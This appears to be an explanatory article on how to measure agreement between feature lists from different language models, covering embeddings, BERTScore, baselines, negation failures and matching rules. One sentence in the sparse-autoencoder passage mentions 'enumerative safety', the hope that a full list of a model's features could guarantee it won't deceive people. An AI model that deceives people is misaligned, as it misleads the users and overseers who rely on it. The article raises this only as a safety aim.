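# Measuring agreement between feature lists from different language models

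## Feature lists from language models and what it means for them to agree

In statistics and machine learning, a feature is a property that items can have more or less of, such as the floor area of a flat, the number of late payments on a loan, or the clarity of an essay's argument. A spreadsheet's column headings already name its features, but essays, interviews and medical notes have no such headings, so for a long time a person had to read a sample and decide what was worth measuring. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do that reading. Given a collection of texts, a model will return a feature list, which is a set of features for one task, each with a name and usually a one-sentence description, often in order of importance.

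Two language models asked to list features will probably not give identical lists. Researchers usually report how far the lists agree as a number. Its meaning depends on where the lists came from and which of several quite different questions the researchers were trying to answer.

### Where the lists come from

The most direct way to get features from a language model is to show it some data and ask for them. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name and a short description of a dataset, the outcome to predict, and 40 randomly chosen rows. The model returned features along with a prompt for measuring each one. A cheaper model then read every text and gave it a score, called a feature value, on each feature.

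*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes a less direct method. Its motivating example is an instructor who drafts a grading rubric from a few essays, notices halfway through grading that grammar matters too, and has to regrade the earlier ones. In the method, a language model compares two items at a time and names their differences, a second call groups those differences into shared features, and a statistical model estimates how each item scores on each feature.

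Social scientists have long done similar work, called coding, in which they tag interview passages with categories ("codes") that they define in a codebook. A model-written codebook is close to a feature list, except that many codes are simply present or absent. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) require every code to have a label, a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, an example, and a statement of whether it has ordered levels.

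A different kind of list describes what goes on inside a model. A neural network turns text into long rows of numbers called activations. A widely used hypothesis, set out formally in *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), is that many high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. To find these directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of a large stock, and to rebuild the original numbers from those few. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) show one such feature, from a model that sorts news articles by topic, that becomes active on words related to sports statistics.

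The autoencoder doesn't describe its features in words, so another language model now usually writes the descriptions. It receives passages on which a feature is active and writes a short phrase, typically 10 to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. To check the phrase, researchers give a model only the description and have it predict where in a new text the feature will be active. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Any such list therefore depends on at least two models, the one under study and the one that wrote the descriptions, and two lists can differ because of either. The lists also come with no ready-made pairing between their features, because each feature belongs to one model's autoencoder, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out,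 so feature 412 in one list has nothing to do with feature 412 in another.

Sometimes the features are fixed in advance and only their weights can differ. One prompt in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) gives a language model a prediction task, such as recognising a type of leukaemia from gene activity, along with the full list of inputs and an instruction to score the importance of each between 0.1 and 1.0. Older research produces similar lists without language models, using explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. These algorithms give each input of a predictive model a number for how far it pushed a particular prediction up or down. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when two such methods explain the same prediction differently. Importance lists are easier to compare than lists whose features are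 not fixed in advance, because both contain the same items and nobody has to decide which ones match.

Finally, people write lists too, and researchers often treat these as the standard for judging a model's lists. *RubricBench* (2026), for instance, matches grading criteria from a model against criteria from human experts. But human lists also vary. *Optimizing Generative AI's Accuracy and Transparency in Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes two people coding the same interview material on midwives' careers and migration. One used a single broad code, "career history", while the other separated academic qualifications from work experience, and it's hard to call either of them wrong.

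### Why researchers compare them

Researchers mostly compare feature lists from different models to check that a result does not depend on which model they used. In *TabAgent*, for example, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) build a small, cheap classifier to take over a decision that an AI agent would otherwise put to a large language model repeatedly, such as which software tools to consider next. The classifier uses features that a language model, GPT-5.4, extracted from records of the agent's past work. These features might reflect GPT-5.4's tendencies more than anything in the records, so Levy and colleagues repeated the extraction with Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without giving any model the others' output, and compared the three lists.

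Arnaudo and colleagues ran the same kind of check on essay grading. Four models from four companies judged identical pairs of student essays in identical order, so only the judge varied within each collection of essays. Tamme and colleagues built an audit procedure around the worry. Several models write codebooks from the same sample of interviews, and each model then applies both its own codebook and a shared one to all the material. Without the shared codebook, it would be hard to tell whether two models had drawn up different categories or had applied similar ones differently.

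Some researchers compare feature lists to find differences rather than agreement. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searches for internal features that one model has and another lacks, though a model that lacks a particular internal representation of a concept may still be able to handle the concept. Interest in internal features also comes partly from AI safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, in which a complete, understandable list of a model's features would guarantee that the model won't do dangerous things such as deceive people. That guarantee would require much more than two models describing the list's entries in similar words.

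The comparison usually starts with an embedding, a vector that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity then scores how alike two texts are by the angle between their vectors, regardless of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) applies it to pairs of human and model labels for each utterance in a set of transcripts. A common variant, BERTScore, compares the texts token by token. For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders.

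Levy and colleagues used both sorts of measure: a BERTScore-style comparison for the features' names and descriptions, and Kendall's tau for their importance. (The importance rankings came from two members of the research team, not from the models, which is easy to miss when the two figures stand side by side in a table.)

### Two lists for grading essays

Suppose a teacher asks two models what matters in grading a pile of essays, most important first.

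| Rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear thesis | use of evidence |
| 2 | use of evidence | clear thesis |
| 3 | organisation | grammatical accuracy |
| 4 | grammar errors | paragraph order |
| 5 | vocabulary range | counterarguments |

When the teacher asks how much the lists agree, the question might be whether they contain the same features, whether they rank them alike, whether their features would give the essays the same values, or whether the features are the right ones. A single figure for "agreement" can conflate these four questions.

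Two names appear on both lists, "clear thesis" and "use of evidence". "Grammar errors" and "grammatical accuracy" share no whole word and have opposite meanings, but most readers would call them one feature. A prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contains a usable rule for such cases: two criteria measure the same thing if knowing the value of one makes the value of the other highly predictable. The rule counts opposites as the same, so the two grammar features match.

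"Organisation" and "paragraph order" are harder. Paragraph order is part of organisation, but so are transitions and a conclusion that follows from what came before. Retkowski, Sudmann and Waibel (2025), in *The AI Co-Ethnographer*, have a category for this. They sort the items of two codebooks into matches, containments (a broad code that covers one or more narrower ones), partial overlaps, and items with no counterpart. Here "paragraph order" is a containment, while "vocabulary range" and "counterarguments" have no counterpart. Whether a containment counts as agreement is up to whoever is counting, and it makes a big difference:

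| What counts as the same feature | Features shared | Share of each list | Share of all distinct features | Shared pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only identical names | 2 | 40% | 25% | 0 of 1 |
| also opposites and rewordings | 3 | 60% | 43% | 2 of 3 |
| also a broad feature with a narrower one | 4 | 80% | 67% | 4 of 6 |

So the overlap is anywhere from 25% to 80%, with no change to either list. (The "distinct features" column divides by everything that appears on at least one list, which is eight features if two are shared and six if four are.)

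The last column, agreement on ranking, also depends on which features are matched. When only features with identical names are matched, the only pair to compare is thesis and evidence, which the models rank in opposite orders, so they disagree completely. When grammar is matched too, two of the three pairs agree, because both models rank grammar below the other two. The models' priorities are the same in both cases. The ranking figure also leaves out features with no match, even though Model B's omission of vocabulary is presumably some evidence of how much weight Model B would give it.

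People who work with importance scores already distinguish some of these things. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed described several ways two explanations can disagree: they can have different top features, the same features in a different order, or opposite signs, as when a bankruptcy counts towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in the other. The grammar features have a mild form of the sign problem. An essay full of mistakes scores high on "grammar errors" and low on "grammatical accuracy", so a teacher who added up the scores on Model A's list would be rewarding mistakes. A feature's name doesn't always show its direction. One of the features that Balek and colleagues chose by hand is called "grammar", and in their coding 1 means that the text contains errors.

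Two models can assign different values to features with identical names. Model A might count a thesis as clear when it appears in the first paragraph, and Model B when a reader could disagree with it. Both lists would have "clear thesis" near the top, but the two models would pick out different essays. In an experiment on artificial cover letters with planted properties, Arnaudo and colleagues count a discovered feature as being *about* a property if its name lies close to the property's name in embedding space, and as *tracking* the property if the letters' scores on the feature correlate with it. A feature can do either without the other. The only way to check tracking is to apply the features to actual items, as in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), where three models rate the same texts on the same eight named features. The lists there are identical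 by design, so any difference must be in the values.

Whether the features are right is a question of validity, which is distinct from reliability. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what its user wants to capture. A teacher who graded essays by their handwriting could give the same marks twice and still learn nothing about the arguments. Tamme and colleagues say explicitly that reliability concerns consistency, not correctness, and add that a model can apply its categories very consistently while those categories leave out distinctions another model would have kept. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when they study how researchers score descriptions of internal features. They test whether the scores are consistent, which they treat as a precondition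 for claiming that the scores capture interpretability, but they leave open whether the scores do capture it.

Comparing Model A's list with Model B's tests consistency, as asking the same model twice would, but across different models. To find out whether the features are right, the teacher needs other evidence, such as grades that experienced markers have already given or the essays themselves. If the essays turned out to be short stories, "clear thesis" and "use of evidence" would be poor guides to quality, even though both models ranked them in the top two.

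## Scoring the similarity of two feature descriptions

A person can quickly judge how similar two features are, such as "grammar errors" and "grammatical accuracy", but two lists of 20 features each contain 400 possible pairs, so researchers usually score them with an embedding model. They mostly use either sentence embeddings, which give each description one vector and each pair one cosine similarity, or BERTScore, which averages cosine similarities between the descriptions' tokens.

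### One vector per description

For two descriptions with embeddings *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the cosine formula is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors' first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it leaves only the effect of the angle. If embeddings had just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have many more numbers, from 300 to 3,072 in the five models that Luisto (2026) compares in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*.

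A single vector represents the whole description, including its subject, tone and sentence structure as well as the property it names. The cosine similarity between two such vectors reflects all of these together, so a researcher can't tell from the score which of them the descriptions share.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed their score for judging machine translations and image captions. It compares a candidate text, written by a machine, with a reference text, usually written by a person. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa first gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it. Each token then pairs with whichever token of the other text is most like it, and the score averages the cosines of those pairs. If the reference has *m* tokens, the candidate has *n*, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between the reference's token *i* and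 the candidate's token *j*, the formulas are

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall (*R*) averages over the reference's tokens and precision (*P*) over the candidate's. F1 combines the two and lies closer to the lower one.

Suppose one model's description is "number of grammar errors" and another's is "grammatical accuracy". Treat the first as the reference and each word as one token, and suppose the token cosines are as follows (the numbers are invented):

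| | grammatical | accuracy | best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| number | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| of | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| grammar | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| errors | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| **best match** | 0.90 | 0.78 | |

Recall is the average of the right-hand column, (0.62 + 0.54 + 0.90 + 0.78)/4 = 0.71. Precision is the average of the bottom row, (0.90 + 0.78)/2 = 0.84. F1 is 2 × 0.84 × 0.71/(0.84 + 0.71), or 0.77. Several tokens can share a partner, as "number", "of" and "errors" all pair with "accuracy" here.

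An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. A token's weight is its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. If "of" appears in 80% of a study's descriptions, "number" in 20%, "errors" in 10% and "grammar" in 5%, their weights are about 0.22, 1.61, 2.30 and 3.00, and recall rises from 0.71 to 0.79. (This calculation omits the slight smoothing that Zhang and colleagues apply to the counts.) The pairing of "errors" with "accuracy" now counts ten times as much as the pairing of "of", although "errors" and "accuracy" are opposites in this context.

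Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little in translation tests and sometimes didn't. They recommend F1 in general. It also suits feature lists because neither model's description is really a reference, and unweighted F1 is the same whichever description goes first. F1 isn't always the best choice, though. On image captions, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with one measure of human judgment, while F1 had a correlation of only 0.32.

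### Why 0.85 can be a low score

Both scores can run from −1 to 1, but in practice they occupy a small part of that range. With the large RoBERTa model, BERTScore is often between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of its developers. Cosines between sentence embeddings vary more. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that human annotators had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cosines for these pairs were between 0.2 and 0.8 with most models, but between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family.

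Texts with different meanings can have a high cosine because of how many models arrange their vectors. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports findings that some language models' word vectors crowd into a narrow cone, and that in BERT and GPT-2 the crowding increases in the upper layers. This uneven spread across directions is called anisotropy. For example, suppose two texts have the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first number represents something all texts have in common and the other two represent what distinguishes them. The distinguishing parts have nothing in common, yet the cosine is 9/10. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) similarly explains that sentence embeddings carry a lot of information about general features of language, which are alike even in texts with quite different meanings.

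To make BERTScore easier to read, its developers rescale it:

$$\text{rescaled} = \frac{\text{raw} - b}{1 - b}$$

Here *b* is a baseline, the average score for pairs of unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues computed it by pairing random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and averaging their scores. Their paper mentions a million pairs, but the later note mentions a million sentences, which would make half a million pairs. Each language and embedding model has its own baseline, with separate values for precision, recall and F1.

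For RoBERTa-large in English, *b* is about 0.83. *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the developers' software page, gives an example in which a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies the same value. A raw score of 0.85 then becomes (0.85 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.83), or about 0.12, while 0.90 becomes 0.41 and 0.95 becomes 0.71. So a raw score that looks like strong agreement can be barely above what two random sentences from the web would get.

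Zhang and colleagues don't regard the narrow range as a defect, because they built BERTScore to rank text-generation systems. Subtracting a constant and dividing by another leaves every ranking and every correlation with human judgment unchanged, and they write that rescaling is "intended solely to increase the score readability". Raw scores are therefore enough to judge which of two translations is better, and to answer some questions about feature lists, such as which of three models' descriptions are most alike. But researchers who compare feature lists usually want to know whether the agreement is high, and for that they need to know what score to expect when there is no agreement.

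Levy and colleagues report similarities of 0.79, 0.88 and 0.76 for the three pairs of models whose features they compared, with a mean of 0.81. They describe their scale as running from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, but they don't report a score for unrelated features, which probably score well above 0. If unrelated features scored 0.30, rescaling to make that the zero point would turn 0.79 into 0.70, which is still high. If they scored 0.70, 0.79 would become 0.30. The published BERTScore baselines can't supply the missing score, because the measure was only "BERTScore-style" and used sentence embeddings.

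The same problem affects cutoffs, such as a rule that two features match if their cosine exceeds 0.8. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* points out that a cutoff suited to one embedding model may not suit another. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking a model's geometry before relying on its cosines.

### A baseline from the study's own descriptions

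Random web sentences are still too lenient a baseline for feature descriptions because they might be about unrelated topics, such as football and mortgages. Two descriptions from an essay-grading study are both about essays, are probably one sentence each, and may both start with "the extent to which". They will score well above the web baseline of 0.83 even if one is about grammar and the other about counterarguments, and a researcher using that baseline would count the excess as agreement.

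*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) states that texts from one domain typically have cosines within 0.05 to 0.10 of each other, even when they express opposite sentiments. Within a single study, a good match may therefore score only a few hundredths above the no-match baseline.

A stricter baseline can come from mismatched descriptions in the same study. The researcher pairs every description on one list with every description on the other, removes the pairs that a reader considers the same or overlapping, and averages the scores of the rest. The two essay-grading lists from the previous section give 25 pairs. Removing four (thesis, evidence, grammar, and organisation with paragraph order) leaves 21. If those 21 average 0.91, a pair with a raw score of 0.93 would rescale to 0.22, compared with 0.59 using the web baseline.

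The spread of the scores for mismatched pairs matters as well as their average. If those scores range from 0.86 to 0.95, a score of 0.93 is weak evidence that two features are the same, since some pairs of clearly different features score higher.

Someone has to judge which pairs are mismatched, although the score was supposed to make that unnecessary. Scoring pairs within each list requires no reading, because the features in one model's list are presumably distinct. The result may be slightly too high, since the same model wrote both descriptions in each pair and probably phrased them similarly.

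*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* converts cosines to the scale of human similarity ratings, using the STS Benchmark, a standard set of rated sentence pairs. The converted scores are easier to interpret, but sharing a topic still raises them. On this scale, as Cao describes it, 0 means that two texts are on different topics, and 0.2 means that they are on the same topic but not equivalent. Any two features of essays would therefore get 0.2 just for being about essays. A study that reports converted scores still needs its own mismatched pairs for comparison.

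### Opposites and negations

Neither rescaling nor calibration helps when a score puts pairs in the wrong order, and opposites often cause this. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a popular sentence embedding model, to compare "Global warming is real" with several other sentences. MPNet gave the claim that global warming is a hoax a higher similarity score than an emphatic restatement of the original sentence. Cao tested nine newer models on a headline about polar bears. Eight scored the headline as more similar to its negation than to a paraphrase that human annotators had rated 0.96, and the ninth scored the two equally.

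BERTScore has the same weakness. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) edited 100 restaurant reviews by changing one word, sometimes reversing the sentiment and sometimes making a harmless change. The reversed versions averaged a BERTScore of 0.85, within three points of the harmless ones.

| Original | Compared with | Relation | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | Global warming is a hoax | opposite | 0.81 (cosine, MPNet) | Truong and colleagues |
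| Global warming is real | There is no doubt that global warming is real | restatement | 0.78 (cosine, MPNet) | Truong and colleagues |
| Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity | the same sentence, negated | opposite | 0.94 (cosine, gte-base) | Cao |
| Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity | Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity | paraphrase | 0.82 (cosine, gte-base) | Cao |
| a review calling a pizza "the best" | the same review with "the worst" | opposite | 0.86 (BERTScore) | Saadany and Orăsan |
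| the same review, with "thin crusted pizza" | the same review with "thin layer pizza" | harmless change | 0.90 (BERTScore) | Saadany and Orăsan |

Single examples can mislead, so Cao also ran the comparison on the STS Benchmark's training sentences, using a program that negated sentences by adding or removing a "not". When annotators had rated a pair between 0.6 and 0.8, or roughly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 52% of cases. When they had rated the pair above 0.8, making the second sentence a near-perfect paraphrase, the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases. The nearest neighbour of "supports claims with evidence" in another feature list could therefore easily be "does not support claims with evidence", even if that list also has a reasonable paraphrase.

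Opposites score high because embedding models learn a word's meaning largely from the words around it, and opposites appear in the same surroundings. Soup, for example, can be hot or cold. Luisto found that the cosines of synonym pairs and antonym pairs had very similar distributions, but that the vectors still contain the distinction. When Luisto subtracted one word's vector from the other's and grouped the differences, the best version of the method sorted about 97% of pairs correctly into synonyms and antonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models' internal representations, where a trained probe can detect antonymy but cosine similarity detects it poorly.

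BERTScore does better than older measures on pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues measured how often a true paraphrase would score above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. BERTScore's F1 reached 76% on ordinary question pairs and 69% on word-swapped pairs, where several older measures fell almost to chance. It should therefore help somewhat to separate "claims that support the evidence" from "evidence that supports the claims", though 69% is too low to rely on much for any one pair.

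### Whether newer models or added training help

Newer general-purpose embedding models have not reliably removed the fault. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tests more than 25 of them on triplets, each containing a statement, a second statement consistent with it, and a third that contradicts it. A model is correct when it places the consistent statement closer to the first than the contradiction, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, scored 74% overall and 57% on triplets where the contradiction was worded almost identically. Its larger versions did no better. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 39%, which is worse than guessing, while the older ADA-002 scored 50%.

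Additional training helps much more. The usual method trains the model on many such triplets so that the consistent text moves closer and the contradictory one moves away. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet on negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, which they generated with GPT-3.5. The cosine between the "real" and "hoax" sentences fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine for the emphatic restatement rose to 0.85. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports large gains from a similar approach on its own set of hard triplets.

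| Test | Model | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consistent or contradictory statement | MPNet | 63.6% | 98.5% | *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* |
| hard triplets | Sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 80.0% | *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* |
| ranking two documents for two contrasting queries (chance is 25%) | MPNet | 8.1% | 40.6% | Truong and colleagues |
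| general document retrieval (a benchmark score) | MPNet | 43.1 | 35.8 | Truong and colleagues |

The last row shows that the retrained model became noticeably worse at ordinary search. The gains may also be narrower than they look. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, the training that added 32 points on hard triplets added only about 3 on naturally occurring data (65.2% to 68.6%). A figure like 98.5% probably reflects how closely the test items resemble the training items more than how well the model would handle feature descriptions, which none of these studies used.

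The embedding model doesn't have to be retrained. Cao reweights its output, giving more weight to the numbers in each vector that best separate paraphrases from negations in a set of examples. The unweighted embedding remains available for other tasks. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, use cosine only to find candidate pairs for a thesaurus of Turkish terms. They note that even a cutoff of 0.85 often lets antonyms through, so they trained a separate classifier to label each pair as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms, which are members of one category, like "cat" and "dog". It reached an F1 of 90%, averaged over the three labels. Most of the 843,000 training pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash at a cost of about $65, so a project of ordinary size could afford something similar. However, the classifier partly learned to reproduce Gemini's judgments.

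### When a reversed feature counts as the same

A high similarity score for opposite descriptions, treated above as an error, may not be an error for feature lists. Personality questionnaires often contain both "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless", and psychologists use the two items to measure a single trait. The second item is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement with it indicates less of the trait. *semanticfa* (2026), which documents a program for analysing questionnaires from their wording alone, explains that researchers flip the answers to such items before analysing the responses, so that a high score on any item means more of the trait.

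By that convention, "grammar errors" and "grammatical accuracy" are one feature pointing in two directions, and they should get a high similarity score. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) describes how Wulff and Mata trained MPNet to score pairs this way. Their model predicted the absolute value of the correlation between people's answers to two items, so −0.7 counted the same as 0.7. Truong and colleagues trained the same model for nearly the opposite purpose. The first kind of training suits a researcher who wants reversed features to match, while one who plans to add up feature values without checking their direction needs something closer to the second.

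Most studies would do better to record separately whether two features concern the same property and whether they describe it in the same direction. Cosine similarity can help with the first but is nearly useless for the second, because the cosine of two sentence embeddings almost never falls below zero, even when the sentences have opposite meanings. Even training a model on signed correlations from real surveys doesn't fully solve this. According to *semanticfa*, one such model, by Hommel and Arslan, predicted positive correlations for 67% of item pairs when the true figure was 59%.

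The direction therefore has to come from outside the embedding. For questionnaires, the scoring key can provide it by listing the reversed items. Language models' feature lists have no scoring key unless the researcher asks for one, for instance by requiring each description to state what a high value means. The researcher can then rewrite the reversed features before scoring similarity. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) used GPT-5.1 Instant to rewrite each reverse-keyed item as a positive statement of the same trait. In the grading example, "grammar errors" would become "freedom from grammar errors", with a note that its values need flipping.

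The convention works only for true opposites, and some features that look like opposites are not. "Supports claims with evidence" and "makes unsupported claims" sound like two ends of one scale, but a long essay can do plenty of both, and an essay that makes no claims does neither. The researcher has to score some essays on both features and check whether one score rises as the other falls, because comparing the descriptions can't settle such a case.

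### Broader features, short names and stock phrases

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that one feature contains another, as "organisation" contains "paragraph order". BERTScore's precision and recall can differ, and the difference sometimes indicates which feature is broader. Suppose the candidate is "grammar" and the reference is "grammar and spelling". If "grammar" has a cosine of 0.95 with its counterpart, 0.50 with "and" and 0.75 with "spelling", precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.73. The lower recall correctly suggests that the reference covers more, but this difference is lost when F1 combines the two scores into 0.83. The difference also depends on wording. A broad feature often has the shorter name, as "organisation" does, and a long description may just be wordy.

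Features from the same category cause a similar problem. "Spelling errors" and "grammar errors" are different features, but they are closely related and appear in the same contexts, much like Tosun and colleagues' co-hyponyms. A single cutoff on cosine similarity can only label such a pair a match or a non-match, which is one reason to consider a classifier with several labels.

Feature names are often only two words long, which gives an embedding model little context. The name "voice" could refer to an author's style or to active and passive verbs, and a model given only the name produces the same vector for both. Some models also give high similarity scores to almost any pair of short texts. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) computed cosine similarities for all pairs of about 80,000 single words. Random pairs scored notably high with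 ADA-002 and with embeddings from the language models LLaMA and OpenELM, and lower with older, smaller models such as Sentence-BERT. On a separate set of word pairs, ADA-002 and OpenELM also had trouble distinguishing related words from unrelated ones. A newer or larger model is therefore not necessarily better for comparing names alone.

Shared words also affect the score strongly when names are short. "Sentence variety" and "sentence length" share one of their two words, so one of the two matches in each BERTScore average is near-perfect.

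Full descriptions supply context, but they also contain stock phrases that can raise the score of unrelated features. Suppose two descriptions both begin "the extent to which the essay shows" and then name unrelated properties. If the seven tokens of the opening match at 0.98 and the remaining three match at 0.60, the average is (7 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.60)/10, or 0.87. Without the opening, it would be 0.60. The most direct remedy is to delete the stock phrase before scoring. BERTScore's rare-word weighting has a similar effect if the researcher computes the weights from the study's own descriptions, because words that appear in all of them get a weight close to zero.

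For sentence embeddings, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* offers a remedy called SQuID, which subtracts the average embedding of all the items from each one. This removes much of what the items share, including genre and topic, and produces the negative values that ordinary cosines lack. Those values need care in short lists, because the vectors add up to zero after the subtraction, so some pairs must have negative cosines whatever the items mean. With five vectors of equal length, the average cosine between different vectors is exactly −0.25. A negative score therefore shows only that two features are less alike than is usual in that study, not that they are opposites.

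### Names alone or names with descriptions

Levy and colleagues joined each feature's name to its description and scored the two together. Names alone would have been a poor basis for comparison. When they ran one model three times on the same data, only 1.6% of the features' exact names appeared in all three runs. But when they counted two proposals as a match if their text was at least 50% similar as strings of characters, between 72% and 95% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another. The model was evidently finding many of the same things but naming them differently each time.

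Loose string matching has its own risks, of course. "Grammatical accuracy" and "grammatical inaccuracy" differ by two letters.

Joining the name to the description is a reasonable default, since the description can clarify an ambiguous name and the name keeps the important words prominent when the description is long. But the joined text still contains any stock phrases, and its scores aren't comparable with scores for names alone, so each version needs its own baseline from mismatched pairs.

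Scoring both versions takes little extra work, and the pairs on which the two scores disagree are worth reading by hand. If the names score far above their baseline and the joined texts do not, the two models may be using one name for different things, as with "voice". If the joined texts score high and the names do not, the models may have listed the same feature under different names, or the descriptions may have little in common beyond their opening words.

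## Matching the features of one list to those of another

Cosine similarity and BERTScore compare two features at a time. To measure how similar two lists are, a researcher also needs a rule for pairing their features, and different rules can give very different results from the same scores.

Suppose Model A lists "claims backed by evidence" (a1) and "range of sources" (a2), while Model B lists "quality of evidence" (b1) and "clarity of claims" (b2). The four possible pairs have the following scores, which are invented to make the rules disagree:

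| | b1: quality of evidence | b2: clarity of claims |
|---|---|---|
| a1: claims backed by evidence | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| a2: range of sources | 0.88 | 0.40 |

### Nearest neighbours, greedy matching and one-to-one assignment

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one on the other list, even if another feature has the same match. Both of Model A's features pair with "quality of evidence", so the average similarity is (0.90 + 0.88)/2, or 0.89. "Clarity of claims" doesn't affect the result. If the matching starts from Model B's list instead, both of its features pair with "claims backed by evidence", and the average is 0.875.

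Greedy matching pairs the two features with the highest score in the table, sets them aside, and repeats with the rest. It pairs a1 with b1 at 0.90, which leaves only a2 and b2, at 0.40, so the average drops to 0.65.

One-to-one assignment chooses the pairing with the highest total. With two features in each list there are only two possible pairings, but with 20 there are about 2.4 billion billion, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. A common version adds features one at a time and rearranges earlier pairs when that raises the total. Here, it first pairs a1 with b1 at 0.90. It could then pair a2 with the free b2, which would add 0.40. Or it could pair a2 with b1 for 0.88 and move a1 to b2, losing 0.05, for a net gain of 0.83. It picks the second option, for a total of 1.73 and an average of 0.865.

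| Rule | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| nearest neighbour, from A | a1–b1, a2–b1 | 0.89 |
| nearest neighbour, from B | b1–a1, b2–a1 | 0.875 |
| greedy | a1–b1, a2–b2 | 0.65 |
| Hungarian | a1–b2, a2–b1 | 0.865 |

A higher average doesn't necessarily mean better pairs. Most readers would probably pair a1 with b1, since both are about evidence, and say that "clarity of claims" has no real counterpart. Greedy matching also pairs a1 with b1, but it gets the lowest average because it then has to pair the leftover features with each other. The Hungarian algorithm doesn't pair a1 with b1, because other pairings give a higher total.

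### Soft matching by optimal transport

Optimal transport allows a feature to have several partial counterparts. Each feature gets a weight, and the weights on each list add up to 1. A transport plan then divides each of Model A's weights among Model B's features, so that every feature on B's list receives exactly its own weight. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from feature *i* to feature *j*, and $s_{ij}$ is their similarity, the best plan maximises

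$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, s_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = w_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = v_j$$

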